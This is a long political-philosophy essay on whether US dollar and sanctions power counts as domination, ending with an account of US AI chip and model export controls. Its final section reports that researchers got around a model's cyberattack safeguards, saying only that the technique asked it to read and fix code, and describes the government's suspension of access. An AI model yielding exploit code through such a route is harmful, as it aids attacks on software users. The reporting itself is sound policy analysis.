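Pettit thinks that rules are not enough and that the people under a power must also share control of it. He suggests a "tough-luck test" for this. Suppose a government decides to build a prison near your house. If you and your neighbours have an equal share in an adequate system of control, you should have good reason to think the decision was just bad luck, not the result of the authorities' ill will towards you.

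Pettit means this test for citizens, but it is useful to apply it to foreigners. BNP Paribas might have conceded that any bank that hid payments on that scale would have faced a heavy fine. The judges of the International Criminal Court could not say the same, because the United States singled them out by name for their rulings. Neither the bank nor the judges had the share in control that the test presupposes. Congress, the courts and the Treasury check one another, but these checks among Americans still leave Americans as a group free to decide for everyone else.

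A foreigner's lack of a vote on another country's laws matters much more when those laws are hard to avoid. Without this distinction, the argument would prove too much, since no country gives foreigners a vote on its laws. New Zealand's banking rules do not seem to dominate anybody in Italy, because an Italian bank can easily avoid New Zealand. Bulgaria cannot so easily avoid a foreign law that decides whether its only refinery can get paid.

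### Exclusion without orders

Most people who lose accounts because of American sanctions lose them because a private bank closes them to protect itself. No American official told the savings bank in Göttingen to drop Rote Hilfe as a customer. Some would conclude that nobody dominated Rote Hilfe and that it just had bad luck with its bank.

Pettit and Lovett would point to the American officials behind the bank, who drew up the list, know how banks react to it and can add names whenever they like. Pettit says that an agent must know about its power in order to have it, and the Treasury meets this condition because it knows what its lists do. It does not need to know each customer's name, just as a king does not need to know the name of every subject.

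Other theorists think this misses part of what happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts a slogan in his shop window to signal his cooperation with the regime. His sign also extends the regime's reach. A bank that closes a lawful account does something similar. When the customer applies to another bank, that bank sees that a competitor has dropped him and has one more reason to refuse. Exclusion can spread this way well beyond what officials have asked for, without any further effort on their part.

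The structural account therefore implies that binding officials may not be enough. If banks carry out this power without officials, by dropping lawful customers out of caution, they also need a reason to keep those customers, such as the order from the court in Göttingen.

North Korea's $25 million is probably the best test of the two accounts. In 2007, banks refused to handle the money even when Washington wanted it moved. Officials evidently could not dispel the fear they had created, which supports the structural view. But the impasse ended once American officials stepped in, which suggests that bankers had feared those officials all along, and not only each other's opinion. The officials mattered throughout, though they had more power to start the exclusion than to end it.

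Another danger is seeing domination in anything that nobody controls. In *What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?*, Cordelli (2025) criticises theories that treat capitalism as a form of structural domination. On some of these theories, owners dominate workers by intentionally supporting the law of private property. On others, markets dominate everyone impersonally. She argues that owning machines or savings does not by itself give someone control over workers, because production under capitalism also depends on what investors expect to be profitable. In her view, citizens who lose control over their common future to investment markets suffer alienation, which is a different wrong from domination.

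Something similar is true of the dollar. American power over banks depends on banks expecting dollar business to stay valuable, and no official controls that expectation. If traders use dollars only because other traders do, it seems better to call that a loss of control than domination. A sanctions list is different because someone wrote it and can change it.

Rote Hilfe may have a complaint even if no one is to blame. Pettit allows that a person who suffers from a structural injustice can complain to whoever could put it right, even a bystander. On this view, Rote Hilfe could reasonably complain to Berlin as well as to Washington.

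### Peoples and their governments

A state has no life to lead and no dignity to lose, and Pettit accepts that the domination of a collective matters only because of what it does to individuals. In *The Domination of States*, Gädeke (2016) explains how it can affect them even if nobody interferes with their private lives. She draws on a puzzle about group decisions that Pettit and the philosopher Christian List have studied.

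Suppose that three ministers will let a company trade with Iran only if Iran is keeping the nuclear deal and the trade is worth the risk:

| | Iran is keeping the deal | The trade is worth the risk | Let the company trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minister | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second minister | Yes | No | No |
| Third minister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the cabinet accepts each reason for allowing the trade, but a majority also rejects the trade. To be consistent, the cabinet has to reason as a body and may have to adopt a decision that most ministers would reject on their own. A group that can do this has a view that is more than the sum of its members' views. An outsider who controls its decisions takes away something the members can do only together. Gädeke's example is a country that gives up its plan for free health care because it expects a more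 powerful party to object. Keeping an agreement with Iran is another thing Europeans could do only together.

This applies most easily to democracies. Pettit's law of peoples gives a claim against outside domination only to states that represent their people. Gädeke quotes him as saying that to extend the ideal to an oppressive state "would be madness". She disagrees, arguing that people keep a collective power to constitute their state even under a government that does not represent them, and that whoever dominates the state dominates them in that power. The Iranian government therefore has no such claim of its own against the United States on Pettit's view, but on Gädeke's, Iranians are wronged both by their government and by the foreign power that dominates it.

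Some defenders of sanctions go further and say that they reduce domination overall, by weakening governments that oppress their people. Pettit has written that one may "applaud certain exercises of dominating control" over such governments. Gädeke replies that domination is a lasting relation, and that this argument wrongly treats it as a single act whose harms and benefits can be added up. The case of Syria partly supports her view. When its government fell, the new one inherited the American sanctions and needed an American president to decide to lift them.

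This argument from good effects also concerns whether domination is justified, so it cannot show that domination is absent. It needs evidence that people under sanctions gain some control over their own government. The evidence from Iran is not encouraging. The main aim of the sanctions was to limit the nuclear programme, and in 2026 the United States stopped families abroad from sending money to Iranians who were not on any sanctions list.

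### Where the theories disagree

The United States dominated Banco Delta Asia, a small bank, under almost any theory of domination. Marilyn Friedman, a critic discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks domination requires actual or attempted interference, and the United States did interfere with the bank. Kolodny would say that a bank cannot have an inferior rank, but that objection is a reason to consider the people behind the bank, such as its depositors.

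Pettit and Lovett would say that the United States dominates a bank that could not do without dollars, even if Washington has never threatened it. Friedman would say that it does not. Thomas Wartenberg takes a position between them, arguing that past uses of power can keep shaping a relationship for a long time. This may include power used against others in the same position, as when workers obey a boss because they have seen him fire their colleagues. Many banks are in a similar position to those workers, having seen the fine for BNP Paribas and the run on Banco Delta Asia.

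Whether European governments are dominated depends on whether a power to retaliate counts as control when nobody has organised it. Whether Russia is dominated depends on whether several governments acting together form one agent. Some theories define domination as the power to wrong others with impunity, and on those theories one would first have to decide whether freezing an aggressor's money wrongs it. Republican theorists hardly dispute that the United States has uncontrolled power over Iran, but they disagree about whether Iran's government can complain of it.

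The theories differ most over Rote Hilfe. For Pettit and Lovett, the United States may dominate the association, but only because it could list the association or punish a bank for serving it. For a structural theorist, the association was already dominated when a worried bank in Göttingen gave notice, whether or not anyone in Washington had ever thought about it.

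## Whether states tolerate it, and what toleration would justify

Rote Hilfe's members never chose the dollar system, but governments have at least some choice about it. Most of them go on using the dollar, and four different attitudes could explain why:

- *Consent.* A government agrees that the United States should have the power to shut others out of dollar payments.
- *A bargain.* It dislikes the power but thinks the benefits of the dollar are worth it.
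- *Resignation.* It believes that it has no alternative and has stopped looking for one.
- *Failure to coordinate.* It would prefer another system if other states moved too, but it would lose heavily by moving alone.

A government that has struck a bargain, or that can't find partners to leave the dollar with, tolerates dollar power, because it could leave if it accepted the losses. A government that is resigned because it believes it has no alternative may also be tolerating that power without knowing it, if its belief is wrong.

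### Staying when everyone would rather leave

An example with invented numbers shows how states could all use a payment system that none of them prefers. Each payoff is what a state gains from the system it uses minus what it loses, including its exposure to sanctions.

| What the state does | What all the others do | Its payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with the dollar | Stay | 10 |
| Moves to another system | Move | 12 |
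| Moves to another system | Stay | 3 |

If a state switches currency alone, its payoff falls from 10 to 3 because hardly anyone accepts the new currency, so it keeps using the dollar. Every other state reasons the same way, although each would gain 2 if they all switched.

Even if governments agree that a joint move would be better, each has to trust the others to go through with it. Suppose the others will either all move or all stay, and a government puts the chance that they move at *q*. Staying is worth 10 to it either way. Moving is worth 12 if the others move and 3 if they stay, so its expected value is 12*q* + 3(1 − *q*), which is more than 10 only if *q* is above 7/9, or about 78 per cent. If a state left behind in dollars would also get only 3, the threshold falls to 7/16, or about 44 per cent.

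Now suppose that a joint move were worth 8 instead of 12. Every state would then prefer the dollar, and every state would stay, as before. Someone who sees only that they stay can't tell the two situations apart, so use of the dollar reveals neither consent nor a failure to coordinate. Staying is also weak evidence of how heavy the burden is. In the original example, the United States could add burdens worth almost 7 to a state that can only leave alone, and the state would still stay.

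Real states can move part of their business and keep the rest in dollars. They can also sometimes move together, as eleven European countries did when they gave up their currencies for the euro in 1999, but those countries had a treaty and a common central bank. The United States can make leaving the dollar less attractive. In November 2024 Donald Trump, then president-elect, threatened the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, with tariffs of 100 per cent if they created or backed a replacement for the dollar. A week later India's foreign minister said that his country had no interest in weakening the dollar. He may well have meant it, but the threat gave him a reason to say it even if he didn't.

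### How much has moved

The ECB's *The international role of the euro, June 2026* (2026) gives these approximate shares for the dollar, the euro and the Chinese renminbi, or yuan:

| Use | Dollar | Euro | Renminbi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central banks' currency reserves, end of 2025 | 57% | 20% | 2% |
| SWIFT messages, 2025 | 48% | 23% | 4% |
| SWIFT messages for trade finance, March 2026 | 81% | 6% | 8% |
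| New international debt in a foreign currency, 2025 | 60% | almost 30% | not given |

Trade finance, the credit and guarantees that banks provide for imports and exports, has changed the most. Since the pandemic the dollar's share of it has fallen by about 6 percentage points, and the renminbi's has risen by about as much.

The dollar's share of reserves was 71 per cent in 2000, though the IMF has since changed its method of counting. By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 56.70 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Dollar’s Reserve Share Slips to 56.70% as Central Banks Expect More Gold* (2026). But the share can fall even if no one sells dollars. If a central bank holds 60 billion dollars and euros worth 40 billion dollars, and the euro rises by 10 per cent, the dollar's share drops from 60 to 57.7 per cent. Kwende, Nephew and Sánchez-Muñoz (2025), in *Dollar’s Share of Reserves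 Held Steady in Second Quarter*, found that exchange rates explained nearly all of the fall in the second quarter of 2025.

Official reserves also leave out much of what governments own. Brad Setser and Alex Etra argue in the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026) that Asian governments have been building up dollars in state banks and pension funds instead. China's state banks report $3.3 trillion of foreign assets, about as much as its central bank holds. Around 70 per cent of the commercial banks' offshore foreign-currency assets are in dollars, compared with 55 per cent of China's official reserves in 2019, the latest year for which it has disclosed the figure. China has also kept some of its official holdings in dollars but moved them from American custodians to European ones, which may make them less visible to Washington.

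Gold has gained more than any currency. At the end of 2025 it made up 27 per cent of official reserves, more than US government bonds at 22 per cent. Most of this gain came from a rise in the gold price. The ECB calculates that at the price of late 2023, gold would have made up only 16 per cent and US government bonds 26 per cent. Dollar assets of all kinds were still the largest part of reserves, at 42 per cent, according to The Northern Miner's *Gold overtakes US Treasuries in global reserve shift*.

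Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024 and about 850 tonnes in 2025. They bought 321 tonnes in the third quarter of 2026, 42 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Central Banks’ Gold Purchases, Gold ETF Inflows Support Global Gold Demand* (2026). Ge (2026), writing for the same company's Chinese service, put the total for the first nine months at 675 tonnes. Gold kept at home is safe from a freeze, as Russia's was, but it earns no interest, and importers can't easily pay for oil with it.

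### Chinese and European payment systems

China opened its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, or CIPS, in 2015 to settle payments in yuan. CIPS handled about $25 trillion in 2025, or about $100 billion each working day, which is a twentieth of what CHIPS settles in New York. It grew by only 3 per cent in 2025, after more than 20 per cent in 2024. In March 2026, after war broke out in the Gulf, its traffic rose to about a third above the average of the previous twelve months. China had also changed the rules in February so that CIPS could process other currencies, such as the Hong Kong dollar.

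mBridge, an experimental platform, lets banks in China, Hong Kong, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia pay each other in digital money issued by their central banks. By January 2026 it had processed about $55 billion, roughly 95 per cent of it in digital yuan. Stablecoins, which are privately issued digital tokens with a fixed value, are growing faster, but almost all of the $300 billion in circulation at the end of 2025 was pegged to the dollar.

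Europe is working mainly on payments in euros. The ECB says it could issue a digital euro, an electronic form of cash, by 2029 if EU legislators pass the necessary law in 2026. It wants Europeans to depend less on foreign companies for everyday payments. European banks have launched Wero, which moves money between bank accounts without an American card network. These projects could help a bank like Banca Etica, which feared losing its cards, but they would do little for a German firm that owes dollars in Dubai.

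Nearly all of this is hedging, which means getting some protection against a cut-off while still relying on the system. Exit would mean that a cut-off no longer did much damage. Russia has come closest to exit among large economies, after sanctions left it little choice. INSTEX never became a working way out for Europe.

Hedging can still make exit easier. If a state's gold and yuan accounts raised its payoff from moving alone from 3 to 6, it would need to be only 67 per cent sure that the others would move too, not 78 per cent. Central banks plan to hedge slightly more. In a 2026 survey by OMFIF, a London think tank for central banks and public investors, respondents planning to cut their dollar holdings outnumbered those planning to add to them by 3 percentage points over the next year or two and by 8 over ten years (OMFIF, *Dollar alternatives*, 2026). *Working group minutes* (Hinge, 2026)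 reports that in November a group of central bankers was still considering gold, emerging-market assets and shares, which its subtitle calls a "cautious exit".

### Sanctions are only one reason to hedge

Some of the hedging is clearly a response to sanctions. Central banks bought much more gold after the freeze of Russia's reserves than before it, and the biggest buyers tend to be in regions with a high risk of conflict. Yet the largest buyer in 2025 was Poland, a NATO member that supported the freeze and has more reason to fear a Russian attack than an American freeze of its own reserves.

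Tariffs and American politics also make the dollar less attractive. When Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April 2025, the dollar fell and interest rates on US government debt rose. Normally, frightened investors buy both the currency and the debt. Cyprus Mail's *Central banks shift reserves from dollar to gold, euro and yuan* (2025) reports that in a survey of 75 central banks that spring, 70 per cent said the American political environment discouraged them from investing in dollars, more than twice the share a year earlier. The size of the debt is another worry, since the US government now spends more on interest than on defence.

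Most central banks have so far complained more than they have acted. In a different survey from mid-2025, fewer than 10 per cent of reserve managers said that American tariffs affected how they allocated their reserves. More than two-thirds of the central banks that took geopolitical risk into account had not changed the currencies they invested in. A defender of the dollar could read this as satisfaction, but central banks that were unhappy and had nowhere better to put their money would be expected to do the same.

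### What governments say

Votes at the United Nations help distinguish between these explanations, because a government can vote against sanctions without giving up the dollar. In October 2025 the General Assembly called for an end to the American embargo on Cuba by 165 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The year before, only the United States and Israel had voted against. In June 2025 the Assembly voted, by 116 to 51 with 6 abstentions, to create an international day against "unilateral coercive measures", meaning sanctions imposed without the Security Council's approval.

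European governments opposed the international day, but most of them voted against the US embargo on Cuba. These votes are consistent, because the EU imposes sanctions of its own but objects when the United States penalises European companies for trade that is legal in Europe. These governments accept unilateral sanctions as a tool, but not every way the United States uses them.

Voting against sanctions at the United Nations requires little of a government, and some governments that condemn sanctions there impose their own informally. China, for example, has restricted trade with countries that offended it. The votes are therefore better evidence of what governments dislike than of how much they would give up to be rid of it.

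Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister and a former governor of two central banks, came close to describing a bargain in a speech at Davos in January 2026. He retold Václav Havel's story of a grocer who displays a slogan he doesn't believe, and said countries like Canada had done the same. They had praised a rules-based order they knew to be partly false because American hegemony provided open sea lanes and a stable financial system. Carney said this bargain no longer worked because great powers were using financial infrastructure to coerce others, and he warned of what happens when "integration becomes the source of your subordination". He called on middle powers to act together but did not propose leaving the dollar.

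The evidence makes full consent unlikely for most states. The bargain fits Canada and Japan, and resignation fits many small states whose banks have no other route to world trade. Failure to coordinate fits the BRICS countries less well than their speeches suggest, because they disagree about which alternative to the dollar they want. China would like a larger role for the yuan. India has proposed linking the BRICS central banks' digital currencies, but it has a border dispute with China and might place a lower value on a system run from Beijing.

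### The case for accepting the order

The dollar's defenders can argue that it benefits its users. A central bank that holds US government bonds can sell billions of dollars' worth in a day without moving the price much, which matters most in a crisis, when everybody wants to sell. The ECB estimates that in 2025 investors gave up about 1.9 percentage points of yearly return for the safety and convenience of US bonds, compared with 0.9 points for German ones. The US figure did not fall after the tariffs. OMFIF's *The dollar is unsinkable for the foreseeable future* (2026) reports that no central bank in its survey expected to reduce its foreign-exchange reserves.

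The Federal Reserve also lends dollars abroad when private banks will not. With a swap line, a loan to Europe works like this:

1. The European Central Bank gives the Federal Reserve euros and receives dollars of the same value.
2. It lends the dollars to European banks that need them, and bears the loss if they fail to repay.
3. On an agreed date it returns the dollars with interest and gets its euros back at the original exchange rate.

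The same fourteen foreign central banks had swap lines with the Federal Reserve in the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. They owed more than $550 billion at the end of 2008 and almost $450 billion at the peak in 2020. Without those dollars, European and Asian banks would have had to sell assets or call in loans, and people with no connection to banking would have lost their jobs. No other central bank has lent to foreigners on that scale.

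Sanctions may be better than the alternatives. In 2022 hardly any government wanted to fight a nuclear-armed Russia, and freezing Russian reserves gave governments an option besides war and protest. A world without financial sanctions might have more wars, or more unpunished invasions. The war with Iran in 2026 shows that sanctions do not always prevent fighting, but defenders of sanctions need only claim that they sometimes do.

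Sanctions can kill people, however. Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot (2025) estimated in *The Lancet Global Health* that unilateral sanctions are associated with about 564,000 deaths a year, a toll similar to that of armed conflict. Countries under sanctions often have other problems, such as bad government, and statistics cannot fully separate their effects from those of sanctions. But even if the true number were much smaller, anyone claiming that sanctions are better than war would have to prove it case by case.

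Finally, no other issuer is obviously better. China restricts the movement of money across its border, and its courts answer to the ruling party. The euro area has no large common stock of safe debt, and the EU uses sanctions as well. Since February 2026 the ECB has offered euro loans to central banks around the world, but it can refuse for reasons that include international sanctions. A new currency like Keynes's bancor would need a world institution that the great powers would have to agree on and would then try to control. The dollar's decline would not end chokepoints either. Farrell writes in *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States now has to defend itself against other countries' chokepoints. China's 2025 limits on rare earth exports are an example.

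### Critics who call it imperial

*Morally Bankrupt*, an essay in the American journal *New Labor Forum*, traces the dollar system to the colonies that the United States took from Spain in 1898. In the Philippines, American officials tied the local currency to the dollar and had the colony keep its reserves in New York banks. The essay presents Bretton Woods as extending this colonial arrangement to Europe and Japan.

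The essay argues that allied governments consented in 1944 because they got three things in return. Poorer countries could protect their industries and control capital flows, gold limited how many dollars the United States could create, and Washington used its financial power for purposes that the elites of capitalist countries shared. The United States has since abandoned all three, and without consent, the essay says, "hegemony collapses into domination".

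The essay also questions how generous the swap lines are. Only five central banks, those of the euro area, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, can count on unlimited dollars without conditions. Most countries have no swap line and must go to the International Monetary Fund, which may demand spending cuts and deregulation. American help can also be openly political. In October 2025 the US Treasury arranged a $20 billion swap for Argentina, and Trump said American generosity would depend on President Javier Milei's party winning that month's election.

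The essay is stronger on this history than on its claim that the dollar has lost its legitimacy. Part of its evidence is that Hollywood's share of the global box office fell from about 85 to 69 per cent in a decade, but we can infer little from this about how finance ministries regard OFAC. The dollar's share of most kinds of business has also changed much less than one would expect if its use depended on legitimacy. Consent may have weakened, as the essay claims, but if so, states can withdraw their consent and still use the dollar.

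There is better evidence that many educated people abroad object to American sanctions. *U.S. Sanctions and the Global South* (Custer 2024) reviews 366 articles on sanctions by scholars from 71 countries and identifies three recurring accusations: that the United States uses sanctions to hold back its rivals, that it behaves like a colonial power, and that sanctions imposed without the UN are illegal and unethical. The articles were in English, and some of the scholars work under governments that punish dissent, so the sample can't show what most people in those countries think. Custer wants to improve American sanctions rather than end them, and she warns that they depend on goodwill and that using them can destroy it.

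### From tolerated to tolerable

Suppose that most states do tolerate American financial power. The argument from the dollar then needs its third step, that what states tolerate is tolerable. This step sounds almost true by definition because "tolerable" can mean either that people are able to put up with something or that they can fairly be expected to. States are evidently able to put up with the dollar, but it doesn't follow that they can fairly be expected to. Critics of John Stuart Mill made the same complaint about his argument from what people desire to what is desirable.

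Toleration might still be evidence that a power is acceptable. Governments know better than outsiders how much American sanctions harm them, and if they put up with the harm, perhaps it is modest. But people also adapt to what they can't change. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) illustrates this with the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A finance ministry that has obeyed OFAC for twenty years may come to see it as a fact of life, and its lack of complaint then reflects its lack of options. One way to check is to see what governments do when they gain an option. After SWIFT moved its European messages out of Virginia, for example, the European Parliament rejected the first terms that Washington offered for access to them.

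The benefits of the dollar don't settle the matter either. A swap line can make a country richer without giving it any control over the United States, and it adds another thing Washington could withhold. Benefits can be a good reason to stay subject to a power, just as a good salary can be a reason to work for a boss who may fire anyone at will, but the salary doesn't show that the boss needs that right. Much of what people value in the dollar comes from large markets and the number of other users, and neither requires OFAC to judge petitions against its own decisions.

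It also matters who tolerates the domination. The parents in Iran who stopped receiving money from a daughter in California had no part in their government's decisions or in the American ones. A democratic government can accept some risks on its citizens' behalf, as it does when it joins an alliance, but a government that nobody can vote out has a much weaker claim to do so.

Toleration still carries some weight despite these objections. If a government could leave the dollar without serious harm but chooses to stay, outsiders should hesitate to tell it that its position is unbearable, and they would need a very good reason to force it to leave. But such a government is barely dominated, so there is little domination for its toleration to excuse.

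Tolerance of one power also would not justify another. Suppose the tenants of a building put up with a landlord who reads their letters, because moving would cost too much. That would not entitle the postman to read them too. If the landlord is wrong to read the letters, the postman would also be wrong. If the landlord's conduct is somehow excusable because the tenants have nowhere else to go, the postman can't use that excuse while the tenants can still hire another postman.

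### When every feasible order involves domination

The dollar's defenders have a better argument than the fact that other states tolerate it. Any currency used worldwide needs an issuer, large banks and courts, and whoever governs these can shut somebody out. If exposure to that power is enough to reject a monetary order, it is also enough to reject one based on the euro or the yuan, and probably one run by a world central bank. An objection that applies to every feasible order is no reason to reject the dollar in particular. The orders should be judged by how they differ, and here the defenders can point to American courts, open markets and the swap lines.

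Calling dollar power "domination" does not settle whether it is justified. Domination comes in degrees, and the feasible orders include more than the present one and its foreign rivals. In the late 1990s the dollar was at least as dominant as it is now, but the United States did not yet cut off foreign banks for handling euro payments to a third country. A dollar order with much less of this power is therefore possible. Adding an independent reviewer for OFAC's sanctions list, like the UN's ombudsperson, would leave the market for US bonds just as deep. Objecting to secondary sanctions that lack outside review therefore does not condemn every feasible order.

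The argument from feasibility also makes toleration largely irrelevant. Anyone who defends the dollar as the best order available has to compare it with real alternatives, including a dollar system with better controls, and whether governments tolerate it is at most a small part of that comparison. Defending any new power would require a new comparison, since its alternatives might be better or easier to achieve than the alternatives to the dollar.

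## The United States restricts AI chips and models, 2022–2026

American power over AI began with chips in October 2022, when the Commerce Department started requiring licences to export the most advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The controls also restricted foreign companies, because they covered chips made with American technology in Taiwan and elsewhere. Commerce later tightened the controls, then allowed limited sales to China of a powerful Nvidia chip, the H200. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls the controls a cautionary tale because Chinese developers narrowed the gap with American ones despite them. It adds that China discouraged its own AI laboratories from buying the H200, to push them towards Chinese chips.

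### The diffusion rule

Until 2025 most countries could buy nearly all the AI chips they could pay for. In January of that year, a week before President Biden left office, Commerce issued what became known as the diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | Almost no limit |
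| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | A cap for each country |
| Countries under an American arms embargo | China, Russia | Practically none |

The cap for each country was equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 2025 to 2027. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards it. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security. Big cloud companies could exceed the cap if they met certain standards. An American company that used this exemption had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one capped country.

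The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run a copy. Commerce required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with exceptions for companies from the allied group. The rule exempted open-weight models, since anyone can download those. A customer in Warsaw could still use an American model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's servers.

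Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were in the capped group, so chips for a data centre in Kraków would have counted against a quota, while chips for one in Leipzig would not. The European Commission objected at once. But the caps never applied. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal came only in November 2026 (Gayed 2026, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*). It is therefore unknown whether more than a hundred countries would have accepted an American quota on their computing power.

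### From 9 June to 1 July 2026

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Mythos, an AI model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms had access by early June. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release.

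On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems that blocked requests that looked like preparations for a cyberattack. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Glasswing partners.

By Friday 12 June the government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites a source close to the company who said that officials telephoned Anthropic and asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without giving details. A letter from the Commerce Department arrived at 5:21 that afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered both models and every foreign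 national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Americans lost access to Fable 5 that evening, as did foreign users in the United States and abroad. The company's older models kept working.

The models stayed offline while Anthropic and the government negotiated. On 23 June an American customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that this letter changed nothing for Fable 5. The partners, all American, were more than 100 companies and federal agencies,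 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available around the world again on 1 July.

### The disagreement about the danger

The government said it feared a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the argument of David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a company trusted by both the administration and Anthropic had shown that Fable 5 could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything.

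Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it found were minor and already known. After two weeks of testing, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried, including a Chinese one, could do the same.

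Anthropic tested these models itself and had a product to defend. But Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document behind the alarm misleading, for much the same reason. So Anthropic seems to have been right that this particular jailbreak added little. The officials may still have been sincere on 12 June, when they had a warning from a credible company and little time to check it.

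Some people suspected other motives. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance and autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials worried about a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it.

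Anthropic objected that the government had acted without a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did not claim that the government should have no such power, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing of advanced models two days before the order.

### An export without anything leaving the country

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, in which it privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a certain export. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment. Commerce had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

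The June letter went beyond this practice by treating a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had never done this before, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Commerce also treated the use of a model as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but never receives any part of the model. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked this power.

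Finally, the letter covered far more people than the rule it relied on seems to allow. Commerce cited a regulation against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied even to a nurse in Ottawa. Commerce also cited a law that lets it set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That law fits better, but it does not settle whether access is an export.

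Commerce had some possible arguments for treating access to a model as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers distillation, which means training a rival model on another model's answers to an enormous number of questions. If those answers can reveal how to build a similar model, giving access may amount to giving away the technology. The essay argues that this reasoning is weak, because export law does not treat showing a program's machine-readable code to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert could work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein suggests that a dangerous answer, such as code for an attack, might itself count as controlled technology. That would be a better argument for blocking certain answers than for blocking all foreigners.

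Despite these doubts, Anthropic had to obey the letter in June before any court could consider it. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Like an OFAC listing, the letter needed no comment period. It also did not need the presidential declaration of emergency that an OFAC listing requires.

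### Allied governments at the G7

The EU had negotiated for weeks to get its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos. Anthropic agreed in early June, but the EU lost access days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, observe that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cybersecurity experts had signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions.

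Christakis, a French law professor, criticised the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. It covered a French engineer defending a hospital's network but not an American criminal. A former US official told The New York Times it was "absurd" to allow exports of advanced chips to China while stopping Canadians in the United States from using a leading model.

Mark Carney was more guarded on 14 June than he had been at Davos in January. "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). But he added that countries would be doing something wrong if they simply accepted the situation and did not diversify.

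The leaders of the G7 met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June. President Emmanuel Macron said it was good that the United States recognised the dangers of advanced AI, but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might switch it off at any moment. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly and said it was in both sides' interest for Europe to use the best models.

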